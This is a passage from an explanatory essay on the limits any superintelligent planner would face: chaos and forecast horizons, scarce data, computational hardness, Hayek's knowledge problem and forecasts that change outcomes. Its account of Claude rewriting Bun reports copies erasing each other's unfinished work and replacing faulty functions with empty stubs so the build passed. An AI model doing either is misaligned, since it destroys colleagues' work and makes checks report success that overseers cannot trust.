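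Sotala argues more generally that the human brain has limits unrelated to how useful intelligence is. The birth canal restricts its size, it uses a lot of energy, and its nerve signals are slow. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these limits allow. Among people, at least, extra intelligence seems to stay useful near the top of the human range. An American study followed people who had scored in the top 1 per cent on ability tests when they were young. In the highest quarter of this group, 32 per cent earned doctorates and 3 per cent got tenure at one of the country's top 50 universities, compared with 20 per cent and 0.4 per cent in the lowest quarter.

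The argument from biology is hard to dispute, and it makes some room above the human level very likely, but it doesn't establish how much. The study of gifted children is less helpful than it seems, because tenure is a competition, and a small difference in ability can decide who gets a post. Sotala thinks the limits on prediction make a single plan that covers every contingency "surely impossible", even for an AI. The AI's advantage would come from learning faster and reacting better when something unexpected happened.

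### Three very large rewrites

In 2026 programmers gave AI systems some jobs too large for one person to do in a reasonable time. One was rewriting Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which can detect many memory errors before a program runs. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it.

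Sumner and Claude first spent about three hours discussing how to translate common patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448 files. For every copy that wrote code, two others looked for faults in it. These reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. At their fastest, the copies produced 1,300 lines a minute, but none of this code worked yet. They then fixed about 16,000 errors that prevented the program from being built, and started on Bun's existing tests. On one version of Linux, there were more than 60,000 tests with almost 1.4 million checks, and all of them passed eleven days after the work began. The work cost about $165,000.

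The copies did not cooperate smoothly at first. About two minutes into the main run, some began using commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. The copies needed rules much as a human team would, although I. J. Good had expected machines to act as one. Later, when Sumner told the copies to make every part of the program build, they replaced some of the faulty functions with empty ones, which helped the program build but did nothing when run. Sumner solved this by telling the reviewers to reject long excuses for workarounds.

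Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, or roughly 700 working days in total. Sixty-four copies of Claude running for eleven days also comes to about 700 days, although Claude's days had 24 hours and many of the copies were checking each other's work. By this rough calculation, each copy did no more in a day than a good engineer, and most of the time saved came from running so many at once. Sumner could not have hired 64 engineers who already knew Bun. The project is therefore good evidence for the advantages of copying and parallel work, but weaker evidence that Claude could plan better than people, since Sumner chose the overall strategy and corrected it when it failed.

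GitHub, whose website programmers use to store and share code, rewrote the software that runs its Copilot assistant in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, and nobody read all of them. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) explains that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. This one took about $120,000 of AI use and three weeks of Toub's own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). At one stage Toub had 15 AI sessions working on separate parts (Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, but *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues built some of the connections to other software and reviewed the work.

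A third project had an even clearer test. Thousands of people had built Git, a program for tracking changes to code, over 20 years. Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote all of it and that the new version passed all of the original's tests. In each of these projects, people could accept more code than they could comfortably read because they had another way to check whether it worked.

### What software has that a society lacks

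The agents that translated Bun could read every line of it, but no government has such a complete description of its country. Osmani (2026) points out in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that even the code of old software can be an incomplete description, because some of the rules the software depends on exist only in other systems or in the heads of the people who maintain it. Far more is missing from any description of an economy. For example, much of what determines how a factory will respond to a lockdown is known only to its manager, and the manager may not have decided yet.

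Programmers can also run the same test as often as they like, and go back to the old version if the new one fails. A government that closes schools in March can't repeat the month with them open to find out whether closing them helped. Software also gives quick feedback. Most of Bun's tests finished fast enough for Claude to go from 972 failing test files to 23 in two days. The effects of an epidemic policy may take weeks or years to appear.

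The rewrites were also easier because the old program showed what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex considers entirely new software harder because people often discover what they want from it only by trying it. A government that wants to improve on its last epidemic policy likewise has no finished version to copy.

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced even under these favourable conditions, all since fixed. One came from a line that both carried out a step and checked that it had succeeded. The Zig line ran in every version of the program, but the Rust line ran only in the version for developers, so the version for users skipped the step. The two lines looked almost the same, and more than a million checks had missed the difference.

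GitHub limited such risks by replacing one component at a time, publishing 135 releases in the process, and it could run the same tests before and after each change. A government could similarly try a policy in one region first, but the policy's effect would be harder to isolate because an epidemic changes from month to month and infected people travel to neighboring regions.

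## What limits bind any planner, however intelligent?

A government often has to act before it knows what will happen. A superintelligence could remove some of this uncertainty by thinking better than the government's advisers. Some would remain for any planner, because small errors grow, data are limited and the best plan may take too long to compute.

### How small errors grow

Two states of a chaotic system that are almost identical at first soon become very different. If a forecaster's initial error is E₀, the error after a time t is roughly

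E(t) = E₀ × e^(λt)

Here e is about 2.718, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest one that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting E(t) equal to this tolerance, dividing both sides by E₀ and taking logarithms gives the horizon T:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperature to within 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees has a horizon of five doublings, or ten days. Each thousandfold improvement in the precision of the instruments would add only about 20 days, because an error grows a thousandfold in ten doublings. A forecast for the same day next year would need an initial error of less than 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees.

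A superintelligence could design better instruments and calculate more accurately, but each improvement would extend its forecasts less than people might expect. Heninger and Johnson add that some of the initial error comes from heat and quantum effects at very small scales, and no instrument can remove it. The rate at which errors grow, λ, differs from system to system. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory implies weather forecasts must eventually fail but doesn't give the rate, and that the first estimates of it came from very simple computer models.

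Fast growth alone doesn't make a system chaotic. Suppose infections double every four days. If a ministry knows this but counts 110 cases when there are 100, its forecast for day 40 will still be only 10 per cent too high. A mistake about the growth rate causes a much larger error. If the ministry counts correctly but thinks that infections double every five days, it will forecast 25,600 cases on day 40 when there will be 102,400. A better planner could correct this mistake by studying the virus, so a bad epidemic forecast may reflect missing knowledge rather than chaos.

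### Does the weather have a fixed horizon?

Under the formula, a forecaster can see as far ahead as necessary by making the initial error small enough. Lorenz's best-known model of chaos, from 1963, behaves this way. But in 1969 he argued that the atmosphere may have a finite horizon that no improvement in measurement can extend. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains why. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days, but errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud double faster still. These errors spread to larger weather systems, so each extra level of detail extends the forecast by less than the one before.

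Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the width of the boxes adds 3.5 days, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. The total approaches but never exceeds 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, halving the initial error always adds the time an error takes to double, which is two days in this table.

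| Number of halvings | Horizon in ordinary chaos (days) | Horizon in Palmer's example (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 9 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 27 | 14.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 14 |

Whether real weather has such a limit remains open. Palmer linked the question to a then-unsolved problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an AI system has since solved that problem by proving that a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. But the existence of singularities in some flows doesn't determine how fast errors grow in ordinary weather.

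*One Saddle Point and Two Types of Sensitivities*, a comparison of Lorenz's two models, cautions against treating either as proof of a universal two-week limit. Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, a letter replying to Palmer, argues that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas because friction between molecules damps such tiny movements. Even if the letter is right about butterflies, Lorenz's argument could still apply to errors in larger eddies and clouds.

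### Testing the limit with AI

GraphCast, an AI weather model, has provided the most direct challenge to the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, made forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, repeatedly adjusting each starting state until GraphCast's forecast came close to the weather already on record. This cut the average error after ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 forecasts run with more precise arithmetic, the adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and measurably better than the unadjusted ones for 33.

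Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent.

Vonich and Hakim have since become less confident. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced its error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they got by adjusting the starting states. A close fit therefore can't show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

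Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21, so some of the correction is probably real. But Vonich and Hakim now doubt that their earlier result shows a longer natural limit on forecasting, because the adjustments may have fitted chance features of each stretch of weather.

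AI weather models may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's argument. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), these models lack the very fast growth of tiny errors on which the argument depends. Their training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems but not the errors they spread.

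Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in time steps of different lengths. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the version with one-hour steps came closer to showing the fast growth of errors, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the version with 24-hour steps. This comparison is imperfect because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps, and each step can add an error. The researchers also trained AI models on a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where they could control which variables the models received. The models given complete data forecast about seven times worse than those given only the slow, large-scale variables at longer intervals.

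Newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts seem to have a similar problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, for one starting date only, and found that they reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. A model without this growth can't be used to test whether the growth limits real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim had suggested that small errors may affect large weather systems only weakly. That could still be true, but the AI models don't establish it.

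The experiments suggest that leaving out detail can improve a forecast. A superintelligence might therefore make worse forecasts if it tried to model every person and firm in a country, and part of its skill would be choosing which details to leave out.

### When averages stay predictable

Forecasters can say how often it rains in March even though they can't say whether it will rain on 14 March next year. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable after the details become unpredictable, and that a superintelligence might predict these statistics better than people do. The European weather centre ECMWF reports that forecasters can predict, months ahead, the monthly sea-surface temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

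Epidemics show a similar mix of chance and regularity. Suppose each infected person infects two others on average, with the number varying at random (following a Poisson distribution). If one infected traveller arrives, the infection will die out by itself about 20 per cent of the time, and nobody can know in advance whether it will. If ten infected travellers arrive separately, the chance that all ten infections die out is about one in eight million, so a planner can be almost sure of an epidemic without knowing which traveller will start it.

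Planners can also act on probabilities. Palmer describes how weather centres typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and how relief agencies send food and medicine before a storm if the probability of disaster passes a threshold. If sending supplies costs $1 million and would prevent $5 million of damage in a disaster, an agency should send them whenever the probability exceeds 20 per cent. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, add that small errors grow fast only intermittently, and that sets of forecasts can give warning of this growth.

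Averages are less useful when they also change unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson call such chaos non-stationary. They also describe multistable systems, which can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. A hospital can use records from 50 winters to decide how many beds it needs for influenza, but only if the next winter resembles the earlier ones. A new virus would make the old averages misleading, and a superintelligence with only those records might not predict the virus.

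### Chaos in the brain

The brain may be chaotic too. According to Heninger and Johnson, single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not others. Nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies uncertainty from the scale of atoms up to human decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

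This would protect people less than it seems to. A fraudster can cheat someone without predicting their exact thoughts, and can change the story if they become suspicious. The health minister in the epidemic example mostly needs to predict totals. If a million people each have a 70 per cent chance of obeying a lockdown and decide independently, the number who obey will almost always be within about 1,000 of 700,000. But real people copy their neighbours and hear the same news, so their deviations cancel out less completely.

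### Limits of data

A planner also needs evidence. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that an AI can't become a much better predictor just by rewriting its own program. The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of data:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

H might be the hypothesis that a virus spreads through the air, and D the data from an outbreak on a ship. P(H) is the prior, the probability the planner gave the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D|H) is the probability of getting these data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of getting them. The result, P(H|D), is the revised probability of the hypothesis.

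Benthall considers four ways a system could improve such a prediction. It could apply the rule more accurately, until it made no errors. It could apply the rule faster, up to the limits of its hardware. It could improve its prior, but not by thought alone, because a good reason to change the prior would have to come from data. It could collect better data, but only by interacting with the world.

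Suppose the ministry tests 1,000 people at random and 20 of them are infected. The best estimate is that 2 per cent of the country has the virus, but chance alone makes anything from about 1 to 3 per cent plausible. Narrowing this range tenfold would take 100,000 tests. If the ministry tests only people with symptoms, more tests will make it more confident in a figure that is too high.

Benthall was replying to Bostrom's scenario of an AI that rapidly improves itself. His argument works against an AI that only thinks, but it doesn't show how well people use the data they already have. A superintelligence might find many mistakes like the impossible cocaine figures without collecting new data. It might also combine the 1,000 tests with hospital records and sewage samples, and choose the next people to test so that it learned more from each result.

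### Limits of computation

Even with perfect data, a planner may not have time to find the best plan. *Facing Complexity* (Gershenson, 2011) gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of simple cells like the one Barak and Edelman describe. Each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules are known exactly and nothing is random, yet Gershenson argues that nobody can predict the resulting patterns without running the game. Some patterns have shortcuts, although no shortcut works for every pattern. A small shape called a glider, for example, moves one square diagonally every four steps, so on an otherwise empty grid it will have moved 250,000 squares after a million steps.

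Computer scientists have studied how hard it is to find the best plan under different conditions. In the easiest case, the planner always knows the exact state of the system and the chance that each action will lead to each possible next state. The standard method starts with the last day and works backwards, finding the best action for every possible state on each day and using the results for the day before. With S states, A actions and N days, this takes about S² × A × N steps. But S can be enormous. A country described by only 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states.

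Planning with partial information is much harder. The ministry doesn't know exactly who is infected, so its plan has to cover every series of test results it might receive. If there are ten possible results each week, there are ten billion possible series in ten weeks. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan of this kind over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly.

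Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that when there is no fixed limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable whether some plan will reach a goal with more than a given probability. No program can answer this question correctly in every case, however long it runs, and this would include a superintelligence running on a computer.

Several planners who share a goal but see different information face a harder problem than a single planner with the same horizon. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed in 2000 that even two such planners can face problems whose difficulty grows with size faster than any polynomial, such as n² or n³. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about computation. The beer game is a problem of this type, because its four players share the costs but see only their own stock and orders. A superintelligence that ran the whole supply chain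 and saw everything would have an easier problem, but so would a human manager with the same information.

All these results concern the hardest cases, and the cases that planners meet may be easier. They also concern finding the best possible plan, though a good one may be enough. For example, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the shortest round trip through a set of cities, but in 1976 Nicos Christofides published a fast method whose trips are never more than 50 per cent longer than the shortest.

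Undecidability matters less when a planner discounts the distant future. If it gives each month 5 per cent less weight than the month before, everything after the first 90 months makes up about 1 per cent of the total weight, so the planner can ignore those months and lose very little. But Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in 2001 that when a planner has only partial information, guaranteeing even a nearly best plan can be extremely hard.

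### How far above people are the ceilings?

These limits apply to both people and machines, so they don't show how large the gap between the two could be. In daily weather forecasting, the gap may be fairly small. The best version of Pangu-Weather that Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, so if the limit is 14 days, forecasts could be extended by less than five days. Sterman's beer-game players were much further from the best possible result, since even a simple formula did far better than they did. Economies and epidemics probably leave more room for improvement than the weather, because people understand them less well and have fewer good measurements, but nobody has calculated the limit for either.

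### Steering without long forecasts

A planner who can act repeatedly may not need a long forecast. Suppose a ship's distance from its course doubles every hour if nobody steers it, and the captain can measure this distance to within ten metres. If the captain corrects the course only once, a ten-metre error will grow to more than ten kilometres in ten hours. If the captain corrects it every hour, he or she needs to predict only one hour ahead, and the ship will never be more than about 20 metres off, however long the voyage lasts.

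Gershenson makes a similar case for adapting to road traffic instead of predicting it. A car's position is hard to predict more than about two minutes ahead, because drivers get distracted and pedestrians step into the road. Gershenson therefore proposes traffic lights that respond to the cars waiting or approaching. Each light gives priority to the street with more demand, so cars on quieter streets wait until they form a group. A large enough group turns the next light green before it arrives. The lights need no central plan and don't communicate directly. Gershenson reports that this reduces waiting times by more than half.

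Feedback is less useful when it arrives late. In the epidemic example, an outbreak grows eightfold before it shows up in the hospital figures. If sewage tests gave the same warning after four days, the outbreak would have only doubled. The ministry might therefore gain more from the sewage tests than from a cleverer adviser. Feedback also can't correct a mistake that nobody can undo, such as starting a nuclear war.

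Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, because a small push can have a large effect. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke worked out how to use this. A chaotic system contains many regular cycles, but it never settles into one because the slightest disturbance drives it away. Their method is to choose one of these cycles, wait until the system comes close to it, and then make a small adjustment each time round to keep the system on it.

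A simple model of an insect population shows how this works. Let x be this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, and let r be a growth rate that a manager can alter slightly:

next year's x = r × x × (1 − x)

When r is 3.8, the population fluctuates chaotically. It would stay constant at one level, about 0.737, but small deviations from this level grow by a factor of 1.8 each year. Suppose the population reaches 0.747, which is 0.010 too high. If the manager does nothing, next year's population will be about 0.018 too low. If the manager raises r by about 2.4 per cent for one year, to 3.893, it will be only about 0.001 too low. The manager can then hold the population steady with even smaller adjustments, without being able to predict what it would have done if left alone.

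The manager has to know how the population responds near the chosen level, measure it every year and be able to change r. The method also works only for cycles the system already contains, and after a large enough shock the manager would have to wait for another chance to apply it. A government rarely has such precise measurements or controls, and an economy may change its behaviour while the government learns to steer it. Unlike the insects, voters and firms can also find out about the plan and change their behaviour in response.

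## Can a planner get the knowledge it needs from a society that reacts to it?

Much of the knowledge needed to make a plan is scattered among millions of people, and economists have disagreed since 1920 about whether a central planner could collect enough of it. Even if a planner did, some of that knowledge would go out of date as people reacted to the plan.

### Hayek's argument

The dispute began when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not compare different ways of making things, because factories and machines would have no real prices without private owners to buy and sell them. Hayek shifted the argument to knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Experts can gather scientific knowledge in one place, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail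 half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Official statistics leave such facts out, because statisticians add together things that differ in location and quality.

People can't put some of this knowledge into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who senses in a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower but can't list the cues.

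Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make decisions, using prices to learn what he needs to know about the rest of the world. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people who use tin economise, though almost none of them know that the mine has closed. Some switch to other materials, whose prices then rise too.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist who favoured socialism, proposed in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when there was a shortage and lowering it when there was a surplus. In the 1960s he added that a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, and that the market was an old-fashioned device for doing the same thing. He conceded that some economic processes were too complex for any computer and would still need a market.

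Lange's answer deals with the calculation but not with how the planner gets the numbers. Take an economy that makes only steel and electricity. Each unit of electricity takes 0.2 tonnes of steel to produce, each tonne of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and households want 90 units of electricity. The power stations must then produce 100 units, including 10 for the steelworks, and the steelworks must produce 20 tonnes. A computer can solve such problems for a great many goods. But if a furnace cracks and the 0.5 becomes 0.6, the plan is wrong, and the foreman knows it before the planner does. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), a paper on automated planning, accepts that this objection still stands and that a planner "would not know what to compute".

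### One report or many conversations

Computer scientists have made part of Hayek's argument precise. Suppose 100 families are choosing among 100 flats, and each would accept several. If every family names one flat and they all name the same one, the planner knows how to house only one family. The planner could ask for complete lists, but these become very long when there are many goods. It could also raise the rent of the popular flat and ask again, so that some families name a different one.

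*Economic Efficiency Requires Interaction* (Dobzinski, Nisan and Oren, 2013) proves that reaching a nearly efficient result can require exponentially more communication in a single round of messages than over several rounds. In its version of the housing problem, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants.

They present this as support for Hayek, but note that a planner who keeps asking questions can imitate a market. Their theorem therefore counts against a planner that collects one enormous report, but not against an AI that talks to every household and factory each day. It also leaves open whether people would answer honestly. A factory manager who expects a target based on the factory's capacity has good reason to understate that capacity.

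### Does AI change the answer?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. It can turn some unspoken knowledge into data that a head office can use, and it lets the head office process much more of it. In their model, a firm has N similar branches, and its head office can process information about K of them. Central ownership is certain to be better than local ownership if

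λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain alone. With 100 branches and an α of 0.2, a head office that can process only 50 needs a λ above 2.4. If AI lets it process all 100, a λ above 1.2 is enough.

The model assumes that AI can collect local knowledge and works out what would follow. As evidence that it can, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to retailers. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart's headquarters has long decided what each store should stock. But tills record much of what a retailer needs to know, and both firms still relied on market prices for everything they bought. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI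 to have more trouble with rare situations, for which there is little data.

AI could also help the branches. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that head offices have unspoken knowledge too, such as how to market a product or run a supply chain. A restaurant owner with a good AI might forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support conclusions about socialism.

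A deeper objection is that some economic knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something. According to the Cosmos Institute, Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Sony's co-founder Akio Morita had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach, and he launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. A superintelligence might have had the same idea from the same observation, but it would still have had to sell some Walkmans to find out whether the idea was right. A planner would therefore need to run many experiments, including some it expected to fail. In a market, people who disagree can each risk their own money on such experiments without anyone's permission.

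Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. On a scale where lower is better, the planner scored 0.10 and the better market 0.27. But only the planner used the table showing which sectors supply which others, and about 40 per cent of sectors in a typical economy had no firm. The simulation also assumed that the planner never violated anyone's rights. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and concludes that the result does not show planning to be better.

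### Forecasts that change what happens

Reflexivity is the tendency of people and institutions to change their behaviour in response to forecasts and plans about them. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible. He reasoned that a forecast from a respected source would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong.

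The health ministry in the epidemic example would face this problem. Suppose 10,000 people will need hospital treatment next month if nobody is warned. A published forecast frightens people into staying at home, and each 1,000 admissions in the forecast prevents 600 real ones:

actual admissions = 10,000 − 0.6 × forecast

If the ministry forecasts 10,000 hospital cases, only 4,000 people go to hospital. If it learns from this and forecasts 4,000 in the next identical outbreak, people relax and 7,600 go. Only a forecast of 6,250 comes true.

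In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such cases, called performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is about. They measure the average error of a forecasting rule f after people have reacted to it:

PR(f) = average of ℓ(f, z), where z comes from D(f)

The outcome z is the number of admissions, and ℓ measures how far the forecast was from z. D(f) gives the probability of each possible outcome once f is in use. In ordinary forecasting, D would be the same whatever the forecaster said, but here a forecaster who improves f also changes D.

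Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong, because a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for their reaction, as the ministry does by publishing 6,250. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used a fixed-point theorem in 1954 to prove that self-consistent forecasts exist. The idea is simple when the forecast is a single number. Admissions can't be lower than a forecast of zero, or higher than a forecast that the whole population will go to hospital. If admissions change smoothly as the forecast rises between these extremes, at least one forecast must equal the admissions that result from publishing it.

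The proof doesn't work if the reaction jumps. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a case that fits the epidemic well. Suppose the government imposes a lockdown whenever the forecast probability that hospitals will overflow is above 50 per cent. Hospitals always overflow without a lockdown and never overflow with one. No single forecast can then be correct. Any forecast above 50 per cent, such as 80, causes a lockdown, so the true probability becomes zero. Any forecast of 50 per cent or less, such as 30, means there is no lockdown, so the true probability becomes 100 per cent.

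The ministry can avoid this problem by making conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. It would say that the hospitals will overflow without a lockdown but not with one. Both statements are correct whatever the government does. Epidemiologists have often published such scenarios and called them projections, according to *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*.

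Other situations have more than one correct forecast. If depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if they expect it to survive, they leave their money in and it does. A sufficiently trusted forecaster could therefore choose the outcome by choosing which forecast to publish. Even when only one forecast is correct, a false one may be more useful. The ministry's false forecast of 10,000 would keep 2,250 more people out of hospital than its accurate one, although fewer people might believe the next warning.

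COVID-19 forecasting suggests that allowing for people's reactions is possible but difficult. Some models greatly overestimated the disease's spread even in the first four weeks of a forecast. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* suggests that this was because people and governments responded to the worsening outbreak, which is not quite the same as responding to the forecasts. In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, a study of American models, allowing for changes in behaviour improved forecasts more than any other feature considered. A simple model with this and two other features did about as well as the best existing ones.

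But forecasters have to know how strongly people will react. If each 1,000 forecast admissions prevented 300 real ones instead of 600, the correct forecast would be about 7,700. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) warns that the strength of this reaction is hard to estimate early in an outbreak, and that different assumptions about behaviour can fit the same data while implying different epidemics. A superintelligence would face the same shortage of early data.

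### When people adapt to the planner

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner can destroy the patterns it relies on by using them. It calls an AI "solipsistic" if its designers treat the world as a fixed source of data that doesn't respond to it. It also argues that most current AI training methods have this fault.

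Two of their definitions describe what goes wrong. Let P(s′|s, a) be the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ after action a, and let π be the planner's policy, its rule for choosing actions. There is endogenous non-stationarity if putting π into use leads others to adapt in a way that changes these probabilities:

P_π(s′|s, a) ≠ P(s′|s, a)

The change may also affect the reward that the planner receives. The train-test-deploy gap is the difference between how well the policy does on historical data and how well it does once others have adapted:

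Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less.

For example, an AI at a tax office might find in old records that people who file in the last hour before the deadline often cheat. It would estimate from those records that auditing x thousand of these filers should recover $10x million. But cheaters notice the audits and start filing earlier, which costs the office $2x² million.

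| Audits of late filers | Recovery predicted from old records | Actual recovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $8 million | $2 million |
| 2,500 | $25 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 4,000 | $40 million | $8 million | $32 million |
| 5,000 | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |

Above 2,500 audits, a policy that looks better on the old records does worse in practice. Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property.

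Trivedi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, using a pattern more must leave a planner worse off. The planner would gain if nobody adapted, but others respond in their own best interests, and their responses change smoothly and harm the planner. If the responses are also strong enough, the harm outweighs the gain. The proof is correct but shows little by itself, because it assumes that the responses are strong enough and doesn't show how often they are. Trivedi and colleagues argue, without proving it, that more capable systems will provoke stronger responses.

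They support this with examples from other research, some of which fit better than others. Search engines ranked pages by the links between them, so spammers created false links and the engines had to change their methods. This is a clear case of people destroying a useful pattern. People who often use satellite navigation become worse at finding their own way, but the navigation still works, so this example shows only that people adapt to a system, not that the system works less well as a result.

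Trivedi and colleagues dispute that a superintelligence could predict how others will adapt, because no historical data can show how people will respond to an AI that has never existed before. People may also react to the prediction itself, and their responses could combine in an enormous number of ways. But the tax office doesn't need to predict everything. It could increase the audits gradually, measure how much it recovers and stop at 2,500, though this would work less well if cheats took years to adapt.

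The conclusion also applies only to AI systems designed as if the world didn't react. Trivedi and colleagues want researchers to train and test AI among others who adapt, and a superintelligence trained that way might avoid much of the problem.

### Strategies that survive adaptation

Trivedi and colleagues compare the planner's position to a repeated game against an opponent who sees the planner's strategy and finds the best reply. Each side then has to model the other's model of it, and so on without end. In two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player can avoid this regress by playing an equilibrium strategy. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and in this kind of game an equilibrium strategy protects a player even against someone who knows it.

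Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player bets another 100 on the last round, either with an unbeatable hand or as a bluff. The opponent can fold, or pay 100 for a chance to win 200. If a third of the player's bets are bluffs, paying wins 200 a third of the time and loses 100 otherwise, which averages to zero, the same as folding. The opponent therefore gains nothing from knowing exactly how often the player bluffs.

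In 2017, Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used an approximate equilibrium strategy to beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. The professionals looked for weaknesses in its strategy each evening, while the program worked overnight on the gaps their play had exposed.

A tax office can use the same principle. If cheating saves $1,000 and getting caught costs $9,000, auditing slightly more than 10 per cent of all taxpayers at random makes cheating lose money on average. The policy doesn't depend on a pattern in old records, so cheats can't defeat it by filing earlier.

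The guarantee doesn't generally hold with three or more players, or when the players' interests partly agree. Such games can also have several equilibria, and Trivedi and colleagues worry that a powerful AI could push a society into a bad one that is hard to escape. Unlike a poker player, a taxpayer can also invent new moves, such as moving abroad or campaigning to change the law.

### Making people more predictable

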